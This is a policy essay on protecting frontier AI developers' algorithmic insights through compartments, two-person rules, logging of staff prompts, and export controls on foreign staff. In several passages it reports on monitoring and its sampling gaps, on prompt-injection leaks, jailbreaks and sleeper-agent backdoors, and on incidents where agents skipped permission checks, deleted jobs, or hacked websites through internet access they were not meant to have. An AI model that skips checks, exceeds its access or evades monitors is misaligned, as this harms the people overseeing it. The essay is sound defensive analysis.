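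Algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents and people's heads, so a developer can't lock them away on a few servers as it can model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report that extends the institute's earlier work on weights, points out that a single training recipe may exist in all three forms. A thief who can't reach the code can look for the documents or try to get the information from an employee.

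According to the report, how hard an insight is to protect depends on how complex it is, how many people need it, where it is kept, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. The insight's value matters little; participants in RAND's workshop said that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A company also cannot revoke what someone remembers, even when that person leaves for a competitor.

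Stolen weights are useful immediately. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief later builds, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A lone employee who wants to cause harm would therefore gain little from most training recipes, while a foreign laboratory might gain a great deal. Methods for improving a trained model that need few resources are an exception, because a small group could apply them to a model that anyone can download.

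The report lists 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier catalogue of ways to steal model weights. The six additions are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, learning them from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets. The recorder that OpenAI found in its conference room would count as surveillance from inside. It would be a good way to learn what executives think the next model needs, though useless for stealing terabytes of weights.

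### RAND's five insight security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five Insight Security Levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. They let developers decide which insights need protection. A developer can aim for different levels for weights and insights, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

The fictional case of Dr. Chen, a researcher choosing training data, shows what compartments would mean in practice. She needs to know how another team's secret recipe, which saves a great deal of computing power, performs with different kinds of data. In a company with no controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

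| Level | What compartmentalization requires | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Nothing beyond ordinary security, so any employee's login opens any team's files | She reads the full recipe |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it, by custom | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Codenamed compartments with member lists and separate nondisclosure agreements, which software enforces | A member of the other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques; it goes through a logged channel and triggers an alert |
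| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; software that tracks copies | Two members of the other team approve; a hidden marker identifies her copy |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, suppliers and staff for the most sensitive compartments | She doesn't know who works on the recipe; an office forwards her request, and the answer comes on a physical drive |

ISL2 costs little and would have prevented some of the trouble at Google and OpenAI. The cost becomes noticeable to a company at about ISL3. From ISL4, staff also need approval for foreign travel, can work remotely only from a few fixed sites, and must submit papers and blog posts for review. At ISL5, the company might house them on site. Los Alamos also housed its scientists on site but let them talk freely there, whereas ISL5 would keep staff in separate compartments even on site.

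The example favors compartments because Dr. Chen knows exactly what to ask. She would do much worse if she had no reason to ask about the important fact, as happened at Oak Ridge. The person writing her summary would have to guess what matters for work they can't see. Some of the measures could also mislead her. At ISL4, a company plants slightly altered versions of its recipes to trace leaks, and an honest colleague who relies on an altered one could waste weeks.

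### Whom RAND consulted

RAND held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, and ten others contributed in writing. They judged whether each kind of attack was feasible for each class of attacker and how well each defense would work. RAND converted their yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared attack with defense to find levels that were too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts in more depth and asked attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to comment on a draft.

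The experts agreed that compartments are essential for protecting insights and that people are the main weakness. They rated some attacks, including those using exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, as feasible even for amateurs. They also largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about physical defenses such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Most of those from intelligence agencies thought these essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Few people denied that security was needed or that it harmed productivity and company culture, but they disagreed, mostly about whether the benefits justified the harm for a given company.

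The group included four specialists in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The agreement on compartments therefore comes mainly from people whose job is to prevent theft. RAND also considered only how to keep insights confidential, not how secrecy might affect the search for flaws in a model.

### OpenAI's tents

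In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had limited staff to projects for which they had specific permission. According to The Decoder, the company called this "information tenting" and had used it for o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry. Staff could discuss Strawberry only with colleagues in the same tent, and Design & Reuse says the secrecy caused friction. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* says even senior staff were walled off from one another.

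These accounts repeat a single newspaper report, which relied on several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Later evidence is mixed, since the "tented spaces" in OpenAI's offices fit the report but the staff complaints about the shared code repository don't. Both could be true if OpenAI restricts access to its flagship projects and leaves everyday research open, though the restrictions would do little good if a project's code ended up where other staff could read it.

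The 2025 accounts link the crackdown to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that OpenAI accused of training on answers from OpenAI's models. Tents can't prevent that, because the answers come from the public product. OpenAI had also released o1 in September 2024, before DeepSeek's model caused alarm, so the use of tents must predate that alarm. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model about four months after o1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, so the tent probably kept the basic idea secret only until launch.

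OpenAI has also restricted what staff do with models. In August 2026, it halted some "internal activities" involving a new model because of its possible cyber abilities, according to a news report posted by Rep. Lieu's office (2026). A company could impose this kind of limit without hiding the project from anyone.

### Whether compartments make models less safe

A developer that hides a project from most of its staff also hides it from people who might notice something wrong with the model. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from April 2025, predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the most advanced secret systems are trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

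- Nobody can yet measure reliably whether a very capable model has the goals its developer intended, so people have to look for flaws, some of which would lead the model to conceal them.
- A larger and more varied group of people finds more flaws.
- Compartments shrink the group that can study the model or challenge decisions about it.
- Compartments therefore make a developer more likely to trust a misaligned model, even as they make theft and misuse less likely.

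The claim about measurement still holds. A developer can now use other AI models to search for flaws, which partly makes up for having fewer people. But those models may come from the same company and share the same flaws, and a misaligned one might deliberately leave flaws unreported.

The claim about numbers is true only up to a point. The serious "Heartbleed" flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went unnoticed for two years because few people were reading the code, although anyone could. Suppose each person who studies a model has an independent 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw, and one person in 1,000 is malicious, as in the invented company. With *n* people, the chance that someone finds the flaw is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, and the chance that the group includes a malicious insider is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

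| People with access | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance of at least one malicious insider |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 3% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

With these made-up numbers, going from 30 people to 300 is probably worth it, but going to 3,000 adds risk for almost no benefit. A subtler flaw would change the answer, because 300 people would probably miss it if each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing it. People who share training and tools tend to miss the same things, so 30 people from different fields might do better than 300 from one team.

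*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, by Hall, Mundahl and Park, describes how computer security specialists have for decades rejected the idea that hiding how a system works protects it from attack. This is a good reason to let people examine a model's safeguards, but a weaker reason to share a training recipe, because the recipe is itself the valuable thing that needs protecting.

### Drawing compartments around techniques

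Whether compartments exclude people who could find flaws depends on where the developer draws them. Someone checking whether a model deceives its users needs to talk to it, see its test results and perhaps study its internal activity, but usually doesn't need to know the technique that made it cheaper to train. A developer could therefore tightly restrict access to such techniques and share safety findings widely, including with staff who have never worked on that model.

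This division is most likely to fail where a technique causes the flaw. A model might learn to mislead its testers because of how the developer rewarded it in training, and a reviewer who sees only a summary of the training might never suspect this. Some techniques also serve both purposes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, as an example of an insight worth stealing, but it is also a way to make models behave better. The developer would have to decide which side of the division such work belongs on.

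Commercial interest could influence that decision. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that leading laboratories already keep some safety research to themselves, and that executives may do so partly so that their company is seen as the only safe one. The post acknowledges that it is speculative in places, but formal compartments would make it easy for a company to withhold an embarrassing finding, and an employee worried about one would have fewer colleagues to discuss it with.

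The AI Futures Project essay goes further and proposes giving at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model that a company uses internally, but not to the weights. It also proposes that companies publish their case for believing the models are safe. The essay argues that secrecy would mostly keep the public uninformed, since China would probably find out anyway, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. But Stalin knew so much partly because of spies such as Fuchs, so the comparison gives little reason to relax controls on techniques. And if one in 1,000 of the outside researchers were malicious, at least ten malicious people would be using models that the company may have thought too dangerous to sell. Outsiders could use versions with safeguards, but they would see less.

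In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. It asks laboratories to publish their policies for handling dangerous capabilities and internal use, rather than share everything about their models. This would let outsiders notice if a check was missing, but not if it was done badly. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could tell the government about their internal systems in return for help with security.

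A developer can also bring in outside reviewers, though only a few. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's reviewers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). Such reviewers don't depend on the company for promotion, and they can look for problems that no single team covers. But anyone who can see across compartments is also a valuable target for spies. ISL5 would bar staff from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so a company at that level would have to choose between applying the rule in full and having reviewers who can see all the compartments.

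### An assistant trained on everything

Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant on all of its code and gives it to every engineer. Instead of asking the other team for a summary, Dr. Chen asks the assistant which data works best and why, and it explains the secret recipe. She hasn't opened a forbidden file, and the repository's logs have no record of her.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count this among their 44 routes. It can be accidental or deliberate. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak code and passwords from private repositories. Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments showed that a model could behave normally until it encountered a trigger, such as a change in the year, and then write insecure code. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. Security staff at frontier developers told RAND they worried that someone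 could similarly train a model to copy secrets to a less protected place.

Ordinary permission checks still work if the assistant looks up documents when someone asks a question. If the developer has trained it on the documents, their contents are mixed into its weights, and file permissions can't control what it reveals. The developer can train the assistant to refuse certain questions, but a jailbreak may get around the refusal. An employee could also piece together restricted information by asking many questions that each seem harmless.

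The report's rules for ISL2 already require a review before a company trains a model on sensitive insights, and confine the model to the same security boundary as the insights. If those rules are applied strictly, an assistant trained on material from two compartments should be open only to people who belong to both, and at ISL5 there might be no such people. It would be more practical to train the assistant on code that everyone may read and let it look up the rest with the user's own permissions. This would make the assistant less helpful, since much of its value comes from knowing what other teams have done.

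A company might still want to give a small safety team one assistant that has read everything. The assistant could detect that two groups had made incompatible assumptions about the same model, as Feynman could after visiting every group in Chicago. The safety team would need vetting and logging at least as strict as for the custodians of the weights, because any member could ask the assistant for any company secret. The team would also have to consider whether the assistant was misaligned, since it would have more information about the company's research than any employee.

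## Two-person rules and logs of model use

Compartments can keep most staff away from a model's weights, but some custodians still have to load the weights onto servers, back them up and move them between data centers. A two-person rule stops any custodian from doing the most dangerous parts of this work alone.

### From missile keys to code review

The US Air Force doesn't allow anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorized people must be there, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Launching a land-based missile takes two officers turning keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

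The armed forces protect their most secret cryptographic keys in a similar way. A safe for Top Secret key material has two locks, and no one may know both combinations. Such a safe would have hindered John Walker, who sold Navy codes to the Soviets. But Walker also recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, who handled the same kind of material, and two such men at one post could have opened the safe.

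A company can also split a digital key into two shares that are useless separately, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If the secret is the number 7, the company picks a random number, say 5, and draws the line y = 7 + 5x. One custodian gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 12, and the other gets its height at x = 2, which is 17. Together they can recover the secret, because 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. A custodian with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because lines through that point can cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and arithmetic on remainders. The key is vulnerable when the custodians combine their shares, because the computer that does the calculation then holds the whole key.

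Software teams use a looser version of the two-person rule, in which one engineer proposes a change to the code and a second approves it before it takes effect. They don't have to be in the same room or act at the same time, so the rule is practical for everyday use. But the approver sees only what the proposer submits, whereas a missile officer can watch what a colleague does.

### The NSA after 2013

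After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule to limit what any of the agency's roughly 1,000 system administrators could do alone. The rule became part of "Secure-the-Net", a program of 40 measures that FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) describes as an effort to tighten controls over data and watch users more closely. According to SC Magazine, the program required two-person access to data centers and machine rooms. The agency also planned to give fewer people special privileges and let fewer use removable media.

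The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Should Take Additional Steps* (2016), an audit required by Congress, examined seven of the measures and found that the NSA had carried out four in whole or in part and had not effectively carried out the other three. Government Executive (2017) reported that the agency had no detailed plan for finishing the program and did not consistently secure its server racks. Unsecured racks weaken a two-person rule at the door because the two people can separate once they are inside. According to Federal Times, the NSA had also failed to reduce the number of privileged users, so the rule had to cover more people than planned.

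In 2019 the NSA's inspector general still found data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls (Defense One, 2019). It isn't publicly known whether the rule ever stopped a theft. But the agency had six years, plenty of money and a recent disaster to motivate it, and it hadn't fully implemented this simple rule. An AI company that expects to implement one fully in a few months is probably too optimistic.

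### Versions for AI developers

The two-person rule appears in the NIST catalogue of security controls as AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization". It requires two people to approve any privileged command or other action on a list that the organization writes itself, so a company could comply with a very short list. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organizations to consider emergencies in which waiting for a second person could put the public at risk.

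Thiergart and colleagues adapt the control for the SL5 Standard by telling developers to focus it on operations that involve covered models or the cryptographic keys protecting them. Any operation on weights needs at least one custodian from SenL-5, the most heavily vetted tier. Software must enforce the rule, either by splitting a key or by refusing to proceed until both people approve. Thiergart and colleagues consider this especially important because private vetting is weak against sophisticated adversaries.

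The SL5 Standard requires two authorized people in every Red Zone. This rule defends well against someone opening a rack or photographing a screen, but less well against misuse through typed commands, because people at neighboring desks seldom read each other's screens.

Anthropic wrote in July 2023 that it was implementing two-party controls, and by May 2025 they were part of ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards for its more capable models. An employee who needs the model weights must log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must approve at the time of the request. Permission then expires automatically. Anthropic emphasizes that this makes one compromised account less likely to expose the weights, which is a benefit even if every employee is honest.

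The rule was still in force in 2026, though possibly with exceptions. In February Anthropic extended its description of the rule to "other sensitive resources" besides weights, but redacted some of the text about it for public safety reasons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a cybersecurity blog's account of the company's latest disclosures, again lists two-party approval, as one of ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which. At the end of August Anthropic said it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It gave no figures, and standing access presumably doesn't require a colleague's approval for each use.

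A developer's rule also may not bind the cloud companies that host its model weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic requires these companies to have equivalent controls, including insider threat protections and approval for access to model deployments. The objection still seems right in principle, since Anthropic can't approve or refuse each action by another company's administrators.

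### How much a second person helps

Suppose a developer has 40 custodians, two of whom are malicious and would help each other. One of the two asks for a copy of the weights, and the system picks a partner at random from the other 39 custodians. The chance that it picks the accomplice is 1 in 39, or about 2.6%.

Honest partners can also let the request through. If they approve without looking 20% of the time, and otherwise refuse, the chance of approval is

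1/39 + (38/39 × 0.20) ≈ 22%

Nearly all of that risk comes from careless partners rather than from collusion.

| Rule | Careless approvals by honest partners | Chance that the theft gets approval |
|---|---|---|
| One random partner | Never | 2.6% |
| One random partner | 5% | 7.4% |
| One random partner | 20% | 22% |
| Two random partners, both of whom must approve | 20% each | 4.8% |
| Partner chosen by the insider, who knows the accomplice | Any | 100% |

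Adding a third person may be less effective than calculated here. The large calculated benefit depends on the two partners being careless independently, but in practice each may assume that the other has checked.

The average also doesn't show differences between people. If a fifth of the honest custodians approve everything and the rest always check, a randomly assigned partner still approves the theft 22% of the time. An insider who can choose the partner will go to one of the careless custodians and doesn't need an accomplice. Random assignment is therefore worth some inconvenience, although a company with staff in several time zones will be tempted to let people ask whoever is available.

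If an insider can withdraw a refused request and try again with a new random partner, the chance of success rises from 22% on one attempt to 53% within three. A partner who refuses should therefore have to report why, and the security team should see the report before anyone else can approve the same request.

The 20% figure for carelessness may even be too low. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, usually asks the employee using it to approve commands that aren't on a pre-approved list. In its February report, Anthropic judged this review weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It thought people probably stop being cautious because almost none of the commands turn out to be malicious. Most users had automatically approved code changes and simple commands anyway. Approving a colleague's request for the weights is more serious, but an approver who has seen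 hundreds of good requests and no bad ones will probably relax in the same way.

Airport baggage screeners have a similar problem because they almost never see a real bomb, so some scanners insert false images of weapons to keep them alert. A developer could likewise insert fake requests that approvers should reject. If its 40 custodians made 10,000 requests a year, adding 200 fake ones would give each approver about five to catch. The developer would also learn how often approvers approve requests carelessly.

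Even an attentive partner can only refuse requests that look wrong. A custodian with a real need to move the weights to a new data center can get access for that reason and then make an unauthorized copy. Limits on outgoing data help because they don't depend on anyone's judgment. At one megabyte a second, copying out a hypothetical two-terabyte model would take about 23 days. Anthropic has preliminary limits like this, and in 2025 it described their aim as making theft very difficult to complete before someone detects it.

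### Acts that suit a second approval

The two-person rule suits copying weights, because few people have a reason to do it and a second person can understand the request. The same goes for deleting backups, giving someone standing access or exempting an employee from logging.

Changes to training are harder to check. Anthropic requires human review before anyone merges code into its shared codebases, and a Claude model also checks whether a change does what it is supposed to do. But these codebases contain only some of the company's research code. A reviewer may spot a suspicious line in a training program but can't read millions of training examples to find the few that plant a backdoor, so requiring two people to approve a dataset mostly establishes who is responsible for it.

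Removing a safeguard is also a good candidate for two-person approval, provided the approval expires. According to The Next Web, the setting that switched off the bioweapon filters for Anthropic's outside workers was meant only for internal use and stayed on for eleven months. A second person might also have approved it, but if the exemption had expired every 30 days, someone would have had to justify it about ten times and might have noticed that it was also disabling the logs.

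The two-person rule should apply to starting dangerous operations, not to stopping them. If an agent is attacking outside computers at three in the morning, the engineer on duty should be able to shut it down alone. A second person can review the decision afterward. The rule also depends on both people being free to refuse, which they may not be when the request comes from an executive who can fire them.

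### Too many questions to approve

Nobody could apply a two-person rule to ordinary model use. If 2,000 employees each sent 100 prompts a day, and a colleague spent 30 seconds reviewing each one, this would take about 1,670 hours a day, the full working time of more than 200 people. AI agents make this worse, because one instruction can lead to thousands of commands. An employee who wants dangerous answers from a helpful-only model can therefore get them without involving a second person.

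Developers can instead log staff prompts and the model's outputs, then check them for misuse. A useful log identifies the employee, the model and version, any safeguards that were off, and any agent acting on the employee's behalf. Developers should store logs where the staff they cover can't edit or delete them. xAI alleges that Xuechen Li copied material and deleted logs to hide it, and a cluster administrator could delete logs more thoroughly.

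How long the log is kept also matters. Anthropic is moving toward keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because a hacking campaign or a weapons project may consist of requests that each look harmless. The same reasoning applies to an employee who spreads such a project over several weeks.

### Who reads the logs

At Anthropic, other AI models do most of the log review. In February 2026, for more than 90% of employees, a Claude model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a third summarized the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

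In tests, the first model caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks in synthetic transcripts and 98% to 100% of attacks in two smaller sets from outside groups. The tests covered only this model, not the filter that discards false alarms. Anthropic built this monitoring to catch misaligned agents, not dishonest employees. Separate security systems monitor activity on servers and laptops to detect malicious insiders.

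By August, Anthropic was sampling some kinds of internal traffic at much higher rates than others, and rud.is lists these rates. The last column below is based on the assumption that Anthropic samples each exchange randomly and independently.

| Internal traffic | Share monitored | Chance of sampling at least one of 100 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasoning in common agent tools | All | 100% |
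| Model reasoning in other traffic that uses tools | 5% | 99% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | Almost 100% |
| Other programmatic traffic that uses tools | 0.2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 2% |

Typing a question about pathogens into a plain chat window would probably belong in the last row. Anthropic has other monitors for misuse such as bioweapons work, which in February ran on much but not all of its internal traffic. In the first two rows, the monitor reads the model's output but not the employee's request, which is a reasonable way to catch a misaligned model but a poor way to judge a person's intentions.

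The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic that it sampled at a rate of 0.2%, as rud.is points out. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed only some of them. It has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents, so the August rates probably understate current coverage.

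If an employee's AI use is not logged, the agents they start may not be logged either. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

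Logs are also useful only once someone reads them. Mowshowitz notes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one set of tests, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before anyone noticed. Anthropic found this in a retrospective review, which it began only after similar trouble at OpenAI. The records at least made the review possible. People may also dismiss alarms raised by automated monitors. In some cases, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

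A developer needs log reviewers with different expertise for different risks. A control researcher can recognize an AI agent that is hiding something, but may not know which biology questions are dangerous. A biology evaluator asks dangerous questions as part of the job, so most of the prompts that look alarming would be routine. The reviewer would have to look for prompts that fall outside the approved test plan, or for answers copied somewhere unusual. The evaluator's teammates could do this best, but friendship also makes them the least likely to suspect the evaluator.

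### What logs deter

No one has published figures on how much logging employees' prompts reduces their misuse of models. Evidence from document leaks is mixed. In 2017 an NSA contractor, Reality Winner, printed a secret report and mailed it to a news site. The agency's records showed that six people had printed it, and that only Winner had emailed the site from a work computer. The logs identified her within days but hadn't deterred her. Linwei Ding disguised his copying to get past Google's monitoring, which suggests that he took the monitoring seriously but thought he could evade it.

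Logging probably works best as a deterrent for people who have a career to lose and doubt they can hide. It does little to stop someone who plans to be abroad before anyone reads the log. To stop that person, the developer needs blocks that act immediately, such as filters that end the session. Anthropic now has such real-time blocks for models that try to escape a test environment.

Logs can also push misuse elsewhere. Abdulrahman Alfozan, for example, allegedly planned his recorder on his wife's chatbot account. Pushing misuse elsewhere would be a partial success if the employee had to settle for a public model with its safeguards on, but much less useful if public models were nearly as capable.

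### Staff privacy

People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and managers, including at work. A complete log of staff prompts could easily hold more private information than a background investigation, and it would keep growing. It would attract spies, as the company's vetting files do, and would also reveal research plans. The people who can search it need vetting at least as strict as that for weight custodians. Searching a named employee's history is rare and serious enough to suit a two-person rule, with one approver from outside the security team.

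Privacy concerns can also leave gaps in monitoring. A fairly small minority of Anthropic's staff opted out of the Claude Code monitoring, some because they worked with customер data that the monitoring system could not yet protect properly. The exemption was reasonable for the customers, but it left some people with access to sensitive data among the least monitored staff, and a malicious employee might look for work that qualified. A better arrangement would let an automated monitor read these transcripts inside the protected system and release only an alert.

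The law may also limit what a developer can record. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether monitoring staff is feasible in California and Illinois. California gives employees rights over personal information their employer collects, and regulates investigative reports about them. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which affects door locks and logins more than the logging of prompts. NIST advises involving lawyers and privacy officials when an insider threat program uses personnel records.

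Most staff would probably accept logging of helpful-only models more readily than logging of everything. A developer could record all use of its dangerous models, forbid personal use of them, and provide a separate assistant for ordinary work, with lighter monitoring and logs kept only for a short time. Employees would then know which conversations a security investigator might read. The developer would need to revise this division whenever the ordinary assistant became capable enough to be dangerous.

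## Foreign nationals and export control

The controls described so far depend on an employee's job, access or conduct. US export law adds one that depends on citizenship. In June 2026 the government applied it to Anthropic, and the company's foreign staff lost access to two of its models.

### The deemed-export rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology that also has military uses. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California would need a license to send a controlled chip design to that country,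 the engineer also needs one to show the design to that person at work.

The State Department runs a second export control system, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for weapons and related technical data. Under the ITAR, releasing technical data to a foreign national counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

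Neither system restricts sharing with "US persons", a group that includes citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum, so a person's legal status can matter more than their background.

| Status of an employee who was born a Chinese citizen | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No deemed export | No deemed export |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No deemed export | No deemed export |
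| Canadian citizen on a US work visa | Export to Canada | Export to Canada and China |
| Chinese citizen on a US work visa | Export to China | Export to China |

Any of these four people might have parents in Shanghai.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. Three days later, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included "foreign national Anthropic employees". The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality, so it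 switched off both models for all of them, and its foreign staff lost access too.

The dispute did not concern the conduct of those staff. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

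Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June he let Anthropic's foreign employees and more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. For four days, a foreign researcher at Anthropic therefore needed a license to use Fable 5 but not the stronger Mythos 5, even though the public had been using Fable 5 two weeks earlier. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

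Officials had earlier floated a much broader measure that would have barred foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models altogether, according to Just Security, which cites reporting by The Information. Companies objected, and the idea did not appear in the executive order on AI that the president signed in early June. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) reports that after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued to the government that America's lead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The withdrawal on 30 June covered only two models and set no rule for future models.

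### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's legal authority for the letter was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as the department's first attempt to control access to an AI model. BIS had told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but he applied it to every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons.

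The *Harvard Law Review* essay focuses on the word "release". Someone who chats with a model never sees its weights, architecture or source code, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could answer that a rival can train an imitation on enough of a model's replies. The essay responds that programmers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version.

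This argument is persuasive for staff who only use a chat window. It doesn't help a cluster administrator who handles the weights, because the essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release. Even then, the company needs a license only if the weights are controlled, and BIS abandoned a planned control on them in May 2025.

One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

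### How many people a ban would affect

No frontier developer publishes its employees' nationalities, but *Just Security* cites two studies of wider groups of AI researchers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that, as of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of authors who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions, though that figure presumably covers only these conference authors.

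Neither study measures the share of staff a ban would exclude. Georgetown's 70% includes naturalized citizens, green card holders and Americans who took a degree abroad. MacroPolo's 38% is based on where people studied, and the conference authors don't all work in the United States. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that the government approved 219 people at Anthropic for H-1B visas, a common visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That count leaves out people on other visas and may include some who have left or become permanent residents.

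Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that applying the June order to every laboratory could make developing frontier models illegal, given how many foreign nationals work on them. That probably overstates the effect, since citizens and green card holders could continue the work, but a company could still lose people it couldn't quickly replace.

### Technology control plans

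Companies that make aircraft, chips and weapons have employed foreign nationals under these rules for decades. They use a technology control plan, which is a set of written procedures for who may see which controlled items and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Under a good plan, most foreign employees work normally and the company isolates the few tasks that require a license. *Just Security* recommends a plan for every frontier developer whose foreign staff might reach controlled information.

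The "substantive contacts" test it proposes for screening comes from section 126.18 of the ITAR. The State Department introduced the test in 2011 for foreign companies that receive American military technology and employ people of several nationalities. It had previously asked those companies for their employees' countries of birth, which caused friction with allies over privacy and human rights.

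Under eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access". The employer looks instead at ties to restricted countries, including the travel, contacts and business links in *Just Security*'s middle band. A home in such a country, pay from it and continued demonstrated allegiance to it also count.

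If an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, such as China, the employer must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. The employee also signs a nondisclosure agreement, and the employer keeps its screening records for five years.

An American laboratory can use the test but can't rely on it as a legal exemption, because section 126.18 covers only foreign employers. A Chinese engineer who passed the same screening in San Francisco would still need a license for controlled work.

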